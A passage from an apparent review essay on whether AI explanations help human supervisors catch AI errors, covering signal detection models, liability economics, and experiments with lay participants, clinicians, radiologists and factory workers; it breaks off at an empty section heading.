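Suppose every output leaves the supervisor with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the overlap is large, and the supervisor overrides an output when suspicion passes a certain threshold, called the criterion. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′. It follows from the catch rate d and the false override rate f:

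d′ = z(d) − z(f)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the invented example with 10,000 cases, the supervisor without an explanation had a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%. Since z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, the sensitivity is 1.80.

The next table applies this to all three supervisors in that example. It gives each threshold in standard deviations above the average suspicion for a right output. "Best H" is what the harm would be, rounded to the nearest 10, with the same sensitivity but the ideal threshold.

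| | Sensitivity | Threshold | H if M = 1 | Best H if M = 1 | H if M = 5 | Best H if M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.80 | 2.05 | 490 | 440 | 1,690 | 1,570 |
| Informative explanation | 2.18 | 2.05 | 415 | 370 | 1,315 | 1,210 |
| Merely persuasive explanation | 1.80 | 2.33 | 445 | 440 | 1,845 | 1,570 |

The informative explanation moves the two curves apart, while the persuasive one only makes the supervisor require stronger grounds before overriding. A hospital could get the same effect as the persuasive explanation, without paying for explanations, by telling its radiologists to overrule the tool less often.

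This also explains why persuasion reduced harm when M = 1. With 5% of outputs wrong and both kinds of mistake equally harmful, the ideal threshold is about 2.54, so the supervisor had been overriding too readily. With M = 5, the ideal threshold is about 1.64, so the supervisor was already overriding too rarely and the explanation increased harm. Changing the threshold can at best bring harm down to the minimum for a given sensitivity, and lowering that minimum requires higher sensitivity.

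*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of people who take advice from an AI. If the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the person does best with no general leaning for or against the advice. If the AI is more accurate, a leaning towards acceptance improves the results. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI, because they do not show whether a system's design has shifted people's thresholds. Such evaluations would miss the effect of the persuasive explanation, for example.

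In the model, a supervisor can minimize harm and still over-rely on the AI by the usual definition. At the ideal threshold for M = 1, a supervisor without an explanation catches only 23% of the wrong outputs and over-relies on the AI in the other 77%, but any other threshold would lead to more harm.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the usual definition for a related reason. If an AI makes the same recommendation on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, the definition counts following the AI as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the supervisor relied on whoever was more likely to be right.

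### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They think faithfulness matters much less for a single decision.

The main example is a maze. The AI says whether there is a way through, and the person has to accept or reject the answer. Without an explanation, the person can trust the AI blindly, ignore it, or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems that are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by going through the connections once.

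A verifiable explanation can make even a very poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that let people recognise every correct answer. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the correct answers and classifies the other images herself, reaching 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is right half the time alone, reaches 55%. The calculation leaves out the time spent checking. Avery has to reject nine wrong answers in ten to gain two percentage points, and might do better to spend that time on the images.

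An explanation may also let people verify a positive answer but not a negative one. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path through a wall does not prove that the maze has none. Similarly, the bleed detector marks the bleeds it finds but not the ones it misses.

Many professional decisions allow little verification. For example, no explanation lets a loan officer check today whether an applicant will default next year. Feature attributions do not normally let a supervisor verify an answer either, and Fok and Weld describe two ways they mislead. First, the AI may give a wrong answer for a credible reason. In their example, it highlights a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects and labels the review positive, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. Second, the AI may give a correct answer for a bad reason, and the supervisor may then reject it. Even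 a supervisor who avoids that mistake has to solve the case from scratch and saves no time.

The same form of explanation can be useful for one task and not for another. Highlighted text does little to help a reader judge the tone of a film review, but a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born.

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable to help. They argue that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the true state, and that an explanation can also help through its connection with other things a person knows. The warning about scans after surgery supports their view, because it is useful without verifying anything about the scan on the screen. Fok and Weld's theory is more convincing for explanations of single outputs. They also devised it to explain earlier experiments,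 so its agreement with those experiments is weak evidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the underlying idea more directly by varying how easily people could spot the AI's mistakes.

### When care changes

The argument for explanation holds care fixed, but supervisors decide for themselves how closely to look. If harm H depends on the amount of explanation E and on care x, the total effect of a little more explanation is

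dH/dE = ∂H/∂E + (∂H/∂x)(dx/dE)

The first term is the direct effect of explanation on harm, with care held fixed. The second is the effect through changes in care. More care lowers harm, so ∂H/∂x is negative. If the explanation makes supervisors less careful, dx/dE is also negative, so the product of the two is positive and adds to harm.

In the invented example with M = K = 1, the informative explanation lowered harm from 490 to 415. Suppose the supervisors find the explanations reassuring and halve the time they spend on each case. Their catch rate drops to 35% while the false override rate stays at 2%, so their sensitivity falls to 1.67 even though they have better information than they had without explanations. They now miss 325 errors and wrongly override 190 right outputs, for a harm of 515. The direct effect of the explanations lowers harm by 75, but the effect through care raises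 it by 100, so the hospital ends up with 25 units more harm than it had without explanations.

The hospital has also saved half its review time. Shavell's test adds the cost of care to the expected harm, so halving the time is sensible if the time saved is worth more than the additional 100 units of harm. If it is worth between 25 and 100 units, the hospital is better off than it was without explanations, but it would be better off still keeping both the explanations and the old review time. A hospital that pays for the radiologists' time but not for all the harm will tend to cut review time too much.

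Explanations can also make people more careful. If checking was so laborious that nobody did it, an explanation that makes it quick may persuade people to start.

### Effort in models of liability

Economists have studied supervisors' choice of effort mainly to work out who should pay when an AI causes harm. The three models in this section do not include explanation as a variable, but they show what might lead supervisors to take more or less care.

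Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, assume that people pay less attention as an AI handles more situations by itself. In their numerical example, a person without an AI always has to act, and the expected harm is 10. An AI with low autonomy leaves 60% of situations to the person, but inattention doubles the harm in each of those to 20, so expected harm rises to 0.6 × 20 = 12. An AI with high autonomy leaves only 20% of situations to the person. The harm in each of those is 30, but expected harm falls to 0.2 × 30 = 6.

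Moving from no AI to low autonomy increases harm but lowers total cost from 50 to 41, because total cost includes the person's effort, which is 40 for each intervention. A technology can therefore be worth adopting even if it does more harm than what it replaces.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) presents a second model, in which users overestimate an AI's accuracy. A manufacturer chooses the AI's accuracy and price. The user sees a prediction, for example that a patient has cancer, and decides how much effort to spend finding out whether an aggressive treatment would benefit that patient. This effort helps by preventing pointless treatment when the prediction is wrong.

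The benefit users expect from effort is proportional to how often they think the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, but a user thinks it is wrong in 5%. The user then sees only half the true benefit of effort and makes too little. Underestimating the error rate by a given amount matters more when the AI is very accurate. An underestimate of half a percentage point also halves the perceived benefit when the true error rate is 1%, but hardly matters when it is 20%.

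Obidzinski and Oytana find that making users fully liable is best if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly. Users then choose the right effort, and the manufacturer chooses the right accuracy because users pay for it. If users overestimate accuracy, making the manufacturer share the liability may be better, depending on two opposing effects. Users who bear less of the loss have less reason to make an effort, but the manufacturer may respond by making the AI less accurate, and users then try harder.

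Obidzinski and Oytana mention explainable AI only in a footnote, where they describe it as a not very successful attempt to correct overestimation. In their model, an explanation would change the error rate that users believe the AI has. A polished justification for every answer would lower this perceived rate and reduce effort, while an explanation that exposed the AI's weaknesses would raise the perceived rate. The effort in the model doesn't go into checking the prediction itself, though, so it only loosely resembles a radiologist's review.

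*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) includes checking in its model. An expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, chooses between a safe action and a risky one that may injure a third party. An AI gives the expert a recommendation, which is worthless if it is a hallucination (a confident output based on false information). The expert can check the recommendation at a cost k, and a check detects a hallucination with probability m. The developer can invest in accuracy, but its customers cannot see how much it has invested.

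If the expert is liable, the expert checks as much as is best for society. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that customers cannot observe. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the expert often checks too little. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that for high-risk activities, holding the expert liable can be better only if it leads the expert to check. Once the technology is so accurate that checking is unnecessary, the developer should be liable.

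The expert checks only when the AI's accuracy is in a middle range. If the AI is very unreliable, the expert ignores it and takes the safe action, and if it is very reliable, the expert follows it without checking. In De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative example, an expert who is liable checks favourable recommendations when the AI is free of hallucinations in 14% to 89% of cases. If an explanation halved the cost of checking, this range would widen to 12% to 95% under the same formulas. Here the explanation leads the expert to take more care, because it lowers the cost of an effective check, and this adds to the explanation's benefit.

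Better supervision may weaken the developer's incentive to make the AI accurate. If the developer is liable and expects the expert to check, it gains less from improving accuracy, because the checks already prevent some of the harm it would have to pay for. Its gain from a small improvement is multiplied by 1 − m, so if experts catch 80% of hallucinations (an invented figure), the gain is a fifth of what it would be without checks. De Chiara and colleagues show that better supervision can therefore lead to a less accurate AI, and that accuracy can fall further than is good for society. This is another way for the fifth premise to fail, even if explaining a system does not technically require making it less accurate.

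They also examine a rule that makes the developer liable only if the expert has checked. Under this rule, experts may check just to escape liability. For low-risk activities, they are most tempted to check pointlessly when the check rarely finds anything, because an expert who finds a fault would be liable again. A hospital that rewards radiologists for opening the explanation, whether or not they learn anything from it, could have a similar problem.

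### Explainability as a choice

*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) models explainability directly, as something a firm chooses. The firm uses an algorithm that may break the rules, and a regulator audits it with some probability. Making the algorithm more explainable costs money, partly because the algorithm may become less accurate. Explainability also makes it cheaper for the firm to find and correct violations, but it may help the regulator find them too.

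If explainability doesn't affect whether audits succeed, the threat of an audit always leads the firm to invest in explainability. If explainability helps the regulator a lot but saves the firm little, the firm makes its algorithm more obscure than it would without audits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm faces a 10% chance of a violation, a 50% chance of an audit and a $5 million fine if the auditor finds a violation. A more explainable system would raise the auditor's chance of finding a violation from 40% to 80%. If the chances of a violation and an audit stay the same, the expected fine rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $5 million = $100,000. The firm will then choose the more explainable system only if doing so saves more than $100,000 in other ways.

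Making firms disclose how explainable their systems are does not reliably lead them to make those systems more explainable. A regulator may take high explainability as a sign that a firm obeys the rules and audit it less, which rewards the firm. But the regulator may also audit explainable systems more, because those audits are more likely to succeed. If the second response is strong enough, disclosure discourages explainability. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that a minimum standard, or even no audits, may then work better. Although their model is about firms and regulators, not supervisors who review single outputs, a developer may likewise have good reason to withhold the explanations that would expose its mistakes.

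In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) include explainability in a model of the supervisor. They compare an "Oracle", a medical AI that gives no reasons, with an "AI Colleague", whose reasoning a doctor can review as they would another doctor's.

With the Oracle, a doctor who rejects a correct answer bears the full liability L, but one who accepts a wrong answer may share the liability with the manufacturer or escape it. If the doctor would bear half of L for accepting a wrong answer, agreeing is safer when the AI is right more than a third of the time. Even if the doctor would bear all of it, agreeing is safer when the AI is right more than half the time. Doctors who want to protect themselves will therefore go along with the Oracle whatever they think. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather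 than to help the patient.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor is fully liable for accepting a wrong answer, because the explanation should have revealed the mistake. Let p be the AI's accuracy, E its explainability and k the doctor's diligence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues assume a catch rate of kpE and a false override rate of (1 − k)(1 − pE). The doctor then does better by assessing each answer than by always agreeing if k is above

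k′ = (1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE]

When accuracy is 70%, this threshold falls from 0.81 when E is 0.5 to 0.5 when E is 1. A doctor with a diligence of 0.8 would therefore simply agree with the less explainable system but assess the fully explainable one's answers, so explanation increases care in this model.

That result depends on the assumed catch rate. In the model, explanation always raises this rate, and always lowers the false override rate for any doctor who is less than perfectly diligent. Like the insurance model of Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, it leaves out explanations that are merely persuasive. Wei and colleagues recognise that an explanation that misrepresents the AI's reasoning could mislead even a diligent doctor, and they would hold the manufacturer liable for that, but their formulas do not include the possibility. They also observe that explainability moves liability from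 the manufacturer to the doctor. This gives manufacturers a reason to supply explanations whether or not they help patients.

*Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025) proposes a similar shift as deliberate policy. A developer's liability would fall as it demonstrates more explainability, measured against benchmarks that industry would help to set. Courts could use the benchmarks to judge whether a harm was unavoidable or resulted from poor design. This proposal also rests on a game-theoretic model.

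The proposed liability discount for explainability would counteract the motive for secrecy that Lambin and Raizonville describe. But in the model of De Chiara and colleagues, liability is the developer's only reason to invest in accuracy, so the discount could weaken that incentive. The proposal also depends heavily on what the benchmarks measure. If explanations score well because people find them convincing, developers could reduce their liability by supplying merely persuasive explanations.

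## Experiments with lay participants

Experiments can measure how supervisors respond to an explanation, which economists have to assume in their models. Most of these experiments have used participants with no professional training in the task.

### The standard design

Most of these experiments share one design. Researchers choose a task that anyone can attempt and for which they know the right answers, such as deciding whether a product review is positive. They randomly assign participants to groups. One group sees only the AI's answer to each case, another sees the same answer with an explanation, and often a third works without AI. The participant always makes the final decision. Since the first two groups differ only by chance and in whether they see an explanation, a difference in their decisions that is too large to be chance must come from the explanation.

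The most informative experiments score people separately on the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong. An explanation that only persuades people to accept more of the AI's answers can still raise their overall accuracy, by an amount that depends on the AI's error rate, which the researchers usually choose. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, in a task with two possible answers. Their accuracy rises by 6 points if the AI is right 80% of the time, but doesn't change if it is right half the time. With separate scores, a deployer can estimate the overall effect for its own system by weighting them by that system's error rate.

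### Early experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. In all eight, the AI was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have looked like a success. Explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would have done better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%.

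Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Each of their 1,626 participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence. Some groups also saw highlighted words in the reviews or, for the LSAT questions, a short written argument.

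On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for that answer reached 88%. In the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, this was because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

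The book reviews were an exception. Explanations made people about 5% more accurate on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried showing participants the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their accuracy did not rise. To correct a mistake, a person has to find the right answer as well as doubt the AI's.

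An explanation can also distract people from a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same price estimates, which came from a simple formula. Some people also saw the formula, with its fixed sum for each bathroom and each square foot, while it was hidden from the others.

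People who could see a formula with only two features became better at predicting its estimates of apartment prices, so they understood it. But they followed its good estimates no more closely than people who could not see the formula. The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's estimate was too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

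The fourth experiment suggests a reason. When a note on the screen pointed out the apartment's odd layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. The people shown the formula apparently had so much to look at that they overlooked the bathrooms. A deployer could add such a warning about unusual cases without explaining the model.

The clearest early success came from five studies with 731 participants, in which Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze, and this path ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

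In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In 50 by 50 mazes, which take much longer to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

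Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues then offered people a choice between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for solving it with an explanation too. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. They seem to weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain, so a deployer can reduce over-reliance through rewards as well as explanations.

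However, every mistake by the AI showed up in these explanations as a crossed wall, and few real explanations expose mistakes so reliably.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive reasons lead to worse decisions, and preregistered their hypotheses. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided predictions that were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only these predictions, while the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

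Accuracy hardly differed between the groups (p = .44, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time). Reliance on the AI did differ (p = .03), mainly because people with neutral explanations followed it more often than people with none. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from people following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they made people slower to decide. The measured decision time excludes the time people spent waiting and reading while the explanation appeared word by word on the screen.

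A chatbot might work better, since people could ask it for the explanation they need. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, then saw the answer of an AI with 70% accuracy and decided again. One group saw no explanations. The other groups could get five kinds of explanation from a dashboard, one of two chatbots with fixed menus, or a GPT-4-based chatbot they could talk to freely.

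People's final decisions agreed with the AI 74% of the time without explanations, compared with 85% to 89% in the groups that saw explanations. Accuracy was 62% without explanations and 63% to 67% with them, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = .059). Every group would have been more accurate if it had always followed the AI.

Explanations made the largest difference when the participant had been right at first and the AI was wrong. In those cases, people without explanations kept their own answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for people with the dashboard and 11% for people with the GPT-4 chatbot. Users of that chatbot were also worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features that had most influenced the AI. He and colleagues suspect the explanations made people feel they understood the AI better than they did.

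The explanations also made sessions much longer. An average session lasted 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the GPT-4 chatbot. People who used the chatbot spent almost three times as long as people who had no explanations and reached nearly the same accuracy, contrary to the argument that explanations reduce harm without requiring more care.

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave science and engineering students two reasoning tests. Written explanations did better in one of the two. The AI was right on six out of ten questions in both tests.

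The first test used visual puzzles, in which a grid of shapes has one missing panel and the student picks the panel that completes it. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into groups of 20. Students who saw the AI's answer with reasons written by a language model corrected 16% of its mistakes (13 out of 80), while those who instead saw the model's probability for each option corrected 38% (30 out of 80). But students who saw written reasons accepted more of the right answers, 84% against 76%. Overall accuracy was 57% with written reasons, 60.5% with probabilities and 53.5% with the answer alone.

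Cohen and colleagues have changed their claims about this result. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that written explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, and that probabilities lead to significantly better recovery. But they reported the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, which is almost certainly a mistake. In the revised version, which has a different title, they report a p value of .055 for error recovery and describe the difference as not statistically significant. There may still be an effect, since the p value is just above the usual limit of .05 and the gap between 13 and 30 corrections is large, but groups of 20 are too small to settle the matter.

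The second test used LSAT questions, with 80 students in four groups. Here the language model's reasons helped considerably. Students who saw them accepted 89% of the AI's right answers and corrected 48% of its mistakes, compared with 63% and 28% for students who saw only the answers. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the model's reasons, 55.5% with reasons written by human experts, 48.5% with the answer alone and 47% with probabilities. The probabilities were a poor guide because the model often gave its wrong answers very high ones.

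The group that saw the language model's reasons also scored above the AI's own 60%. But no group answered the questions without the AI, so the experiment does not establish complementary performance. Cohen and colleagues again report identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, so the improvement in recovery needs separate confirmation.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants would struggle to check. They showed 125 high school graduates eight AI answers each to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives the results for five groups of 25. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

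| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| Answer and a summary of the visible reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Answer and the full visible reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong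 ones, was 0.16 with the answer only, 0.54 with two-sided arguments and 0.57 with the full reasoning. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

All these sensitivities are low. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point gap, such as the one between 54% and 47%, could easily be due to chance.

People also judged answers more accurately when they found the full reasoning unhelpful. They accepted 36% of those answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% and 56% when they found the reasoning helpful. Confusing reasoning may therefore be a useful warning sign. People who saw a summary and found it unhelpful judged only 58% of the answers correctly, so summaries, which are mostly what the major AI companies show their users, may remove some of the warning.

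### Could people check the answer?

The results look less contradictory when sorted by whether the explanation was verifiable.

| Explanation | Could people check the answer with it? | Effect on the AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Path drawn on a large maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Yes, by looking for a crossed wall | People accepted fewer |
| Written directions through a maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Only by tracing every step | No clear change |
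| Language model's reasons on LSAT questions (Cohen and colleagues) | Partly, by comparing them with the question | People corrected more |
| Human-written arguments on LSAT questions (Bansal and colleagues) | Partly, by comparing them with the question | People corrected fewer |
| Highlighted words in beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | Only by reading the whole review | People corrected fewer |
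| Pricing formula (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | They could check the sum but not the price | People corrected the large error less |
| Reasons for predictions about income and grades (Marusich and colleagues) | No | People accepted more |
| Dashboard or chatbot about loans (He and colleagues) | No | People gave up more of their own right answers |

The pattern fits well with the results on mazes, loans, and predictions about income and grades. It could also explain why written explanations did much worse on visual puzzles than on LSAT questions. A student has to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture, much as the maze solvers had to trace written directions, while an LSAT question is already in words.

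Written arguments on LSAT questions helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, and it is not clear why. The comparison groups differed, since Bansal and colleagues showed everyone the AI's confidence, but the way the explanations were written may matter more. In their experiment, which was the earlier one, a researcher wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length as those for right answers, so the explanations looked much alike whether the AI was right or wrong. In the later experiment, a language model gave its own reasons for its mistakes, and some of these may have been visibly bad. Nobody has tested this by giving both kinds of argument to the same group of people.

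Explanations that are not verifiable can also help, as Guo and colleagues argued. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes from personal data and occupations from short biographies. Scores for each feature led people to follow wrong predictions. Two similar past cases, shown with the AI's predictions and the true answers, reduced over-reliance, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. People can't verify a stranger's income from two other people's incomes, but if they see that the AI was wrong about a similar person, they have a reason to doubt it this time. The sample was small, and most participants had plenty of experience with machine learning, so the result may not carry over to people who know less about AI.

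The two-sided arguments and full reasoning in the exam experiment may have worked similarly, if they helped at all. They did not let people solve the problems but may have shown where an answer was weak.

### From the experiment to the workplace

These experiments isolate the effect of an explanation well, but a deployer cannot apply the numbers directly. A mistake usually cost the participant a few cents. In the maze studies, people relied on the AI less blindly when more money was at stake, so low pay may exaggerate over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not hold when a wrong decision has serious consequences.

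The sessions were also short, typically between 13 minutes and an hour, which leaves little time to learn an AI's usual mistakes. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. told participants after every decision whether it had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years for such feedback. The language models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o, are now far behind the best ones. Marusich et al. compared their explanations with text from newer models and expect similar results, but they have not tested the newer text on people.

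The AI was also wrong unusually often. Its error rate was 16% for the reviews, 20% for the mazes, 30% for the loans, 40% in both tests by Cohen and colleagues and 50% for the exam problems. The error rate can change which of two designs works better. In the visual puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected 21 percentage points more of the AI's mistakes than students shown written reasons, but accepted 8 points fewer of its right answers. With an error rate of 40%, the students shown probabilities were 3.5 points more accurate overall. If people behaved exactly the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, those shown probabilities would be about 7 points less accurate. They probably would not, since mistakes would be rare and checking would seldom find one.

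Accuracy also differs from harm because one kind of mistake can do more harm than another. In that 5% case, probabilities would still lead to less harm if missing an error were more than about 7.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. The experiments could not show how people handle such a difference, because participants paid for accuracy earned the same for every right answer, whichever kind of mistake they avoided.

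## Experiments with professionals

Professionals can compare an explanation with what they know about the task, so they should be better than lay participants at recognising a bad one. But if Guo and colleagues are right, professionals may also have less to gain, because they already get more of the useful information from the case itself. Some experiments with professionals vary only the AI's accuracy, so they can show how much care supervisors take but not what an explanation would add.

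### A biased model in the hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) varied both the explanation and the quality of the AI. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, saw the patients' laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

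Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's ratings. For three of those six, the ratings came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the X-ray for every rating.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and even that may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, which is consistent with a useful effect but not with full protection.

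According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heatmaps showed its mistake by highlighting features outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density indicates a patient's age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour says a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. Someone who doesn't know that a model can estimate age from bones may see colour over the ribs and think the heatmap is imprecise.

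The result was awkward for regulators because the US Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results, from two experiments that varied only the explanation. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Next to each image they saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 meant a likely defect. One group also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to deviate from a faultless one. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at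 least one. They also saw an AI score, and one group saw a heatmap as well.

The AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged five images in each experiment (three false alarms and two misses), an error rate of 2.5% for the boards and 10% for the X-rays.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
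| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

In the factory, the heatmaps improved both rates. The workers' sensitivity (d′) rose from about 2.6 to 4.1. An average worker misjudged about 13 of the 200 boards without heatmaps and about 3 with them, while the AI alone misjudged 5.

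Few of the additional right decisions came from catching AI errors, though. There were only five errors to find, so a ten-point rise in the catch rate amounts to half an error per worker. Nearly all the rest of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions. This still mattered for safety. With heatmaps, workers found about three more of the 28 defective boards, mostly because they dismissed fewer of the AI's correct warnings. The catch rates are also less certain than they look, because all 48 people judged the same five images.

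The heatmaps lowered the share of the AI's mistakes that the radiologists caught, from 58% to 51%. Sensitivity rose only slightly, from about 0.8 to 0.9, and most of the change was that the radiologists became more willing to accept the AI's answer. Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help people follow right predictions and overrule wrong ones. They call their results generalisable, which is fair for overall accuracy but not for catching the AI's mistakes.

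Patients would probably have been better off with the heatmaps. Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, but those with heatmaps reported lesions on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays, compared with about 14 for those without. That is about four fewer false alarms per 50 images, and each false alarm might have led to an unnecessary CT scan.

On its own, the AI would have raised only three false alarms but missed two of the seven lesions, whereas radiologists missed fewer than one on average. On these figures, radiologists with heatmaps do less harm than the AI alone if a missed lesion is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. For radiologists without heatmaps to do less harm than the AI alone, a missed lesion would have to be more than about eight times as harmful.

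### Doctors who reject good advice

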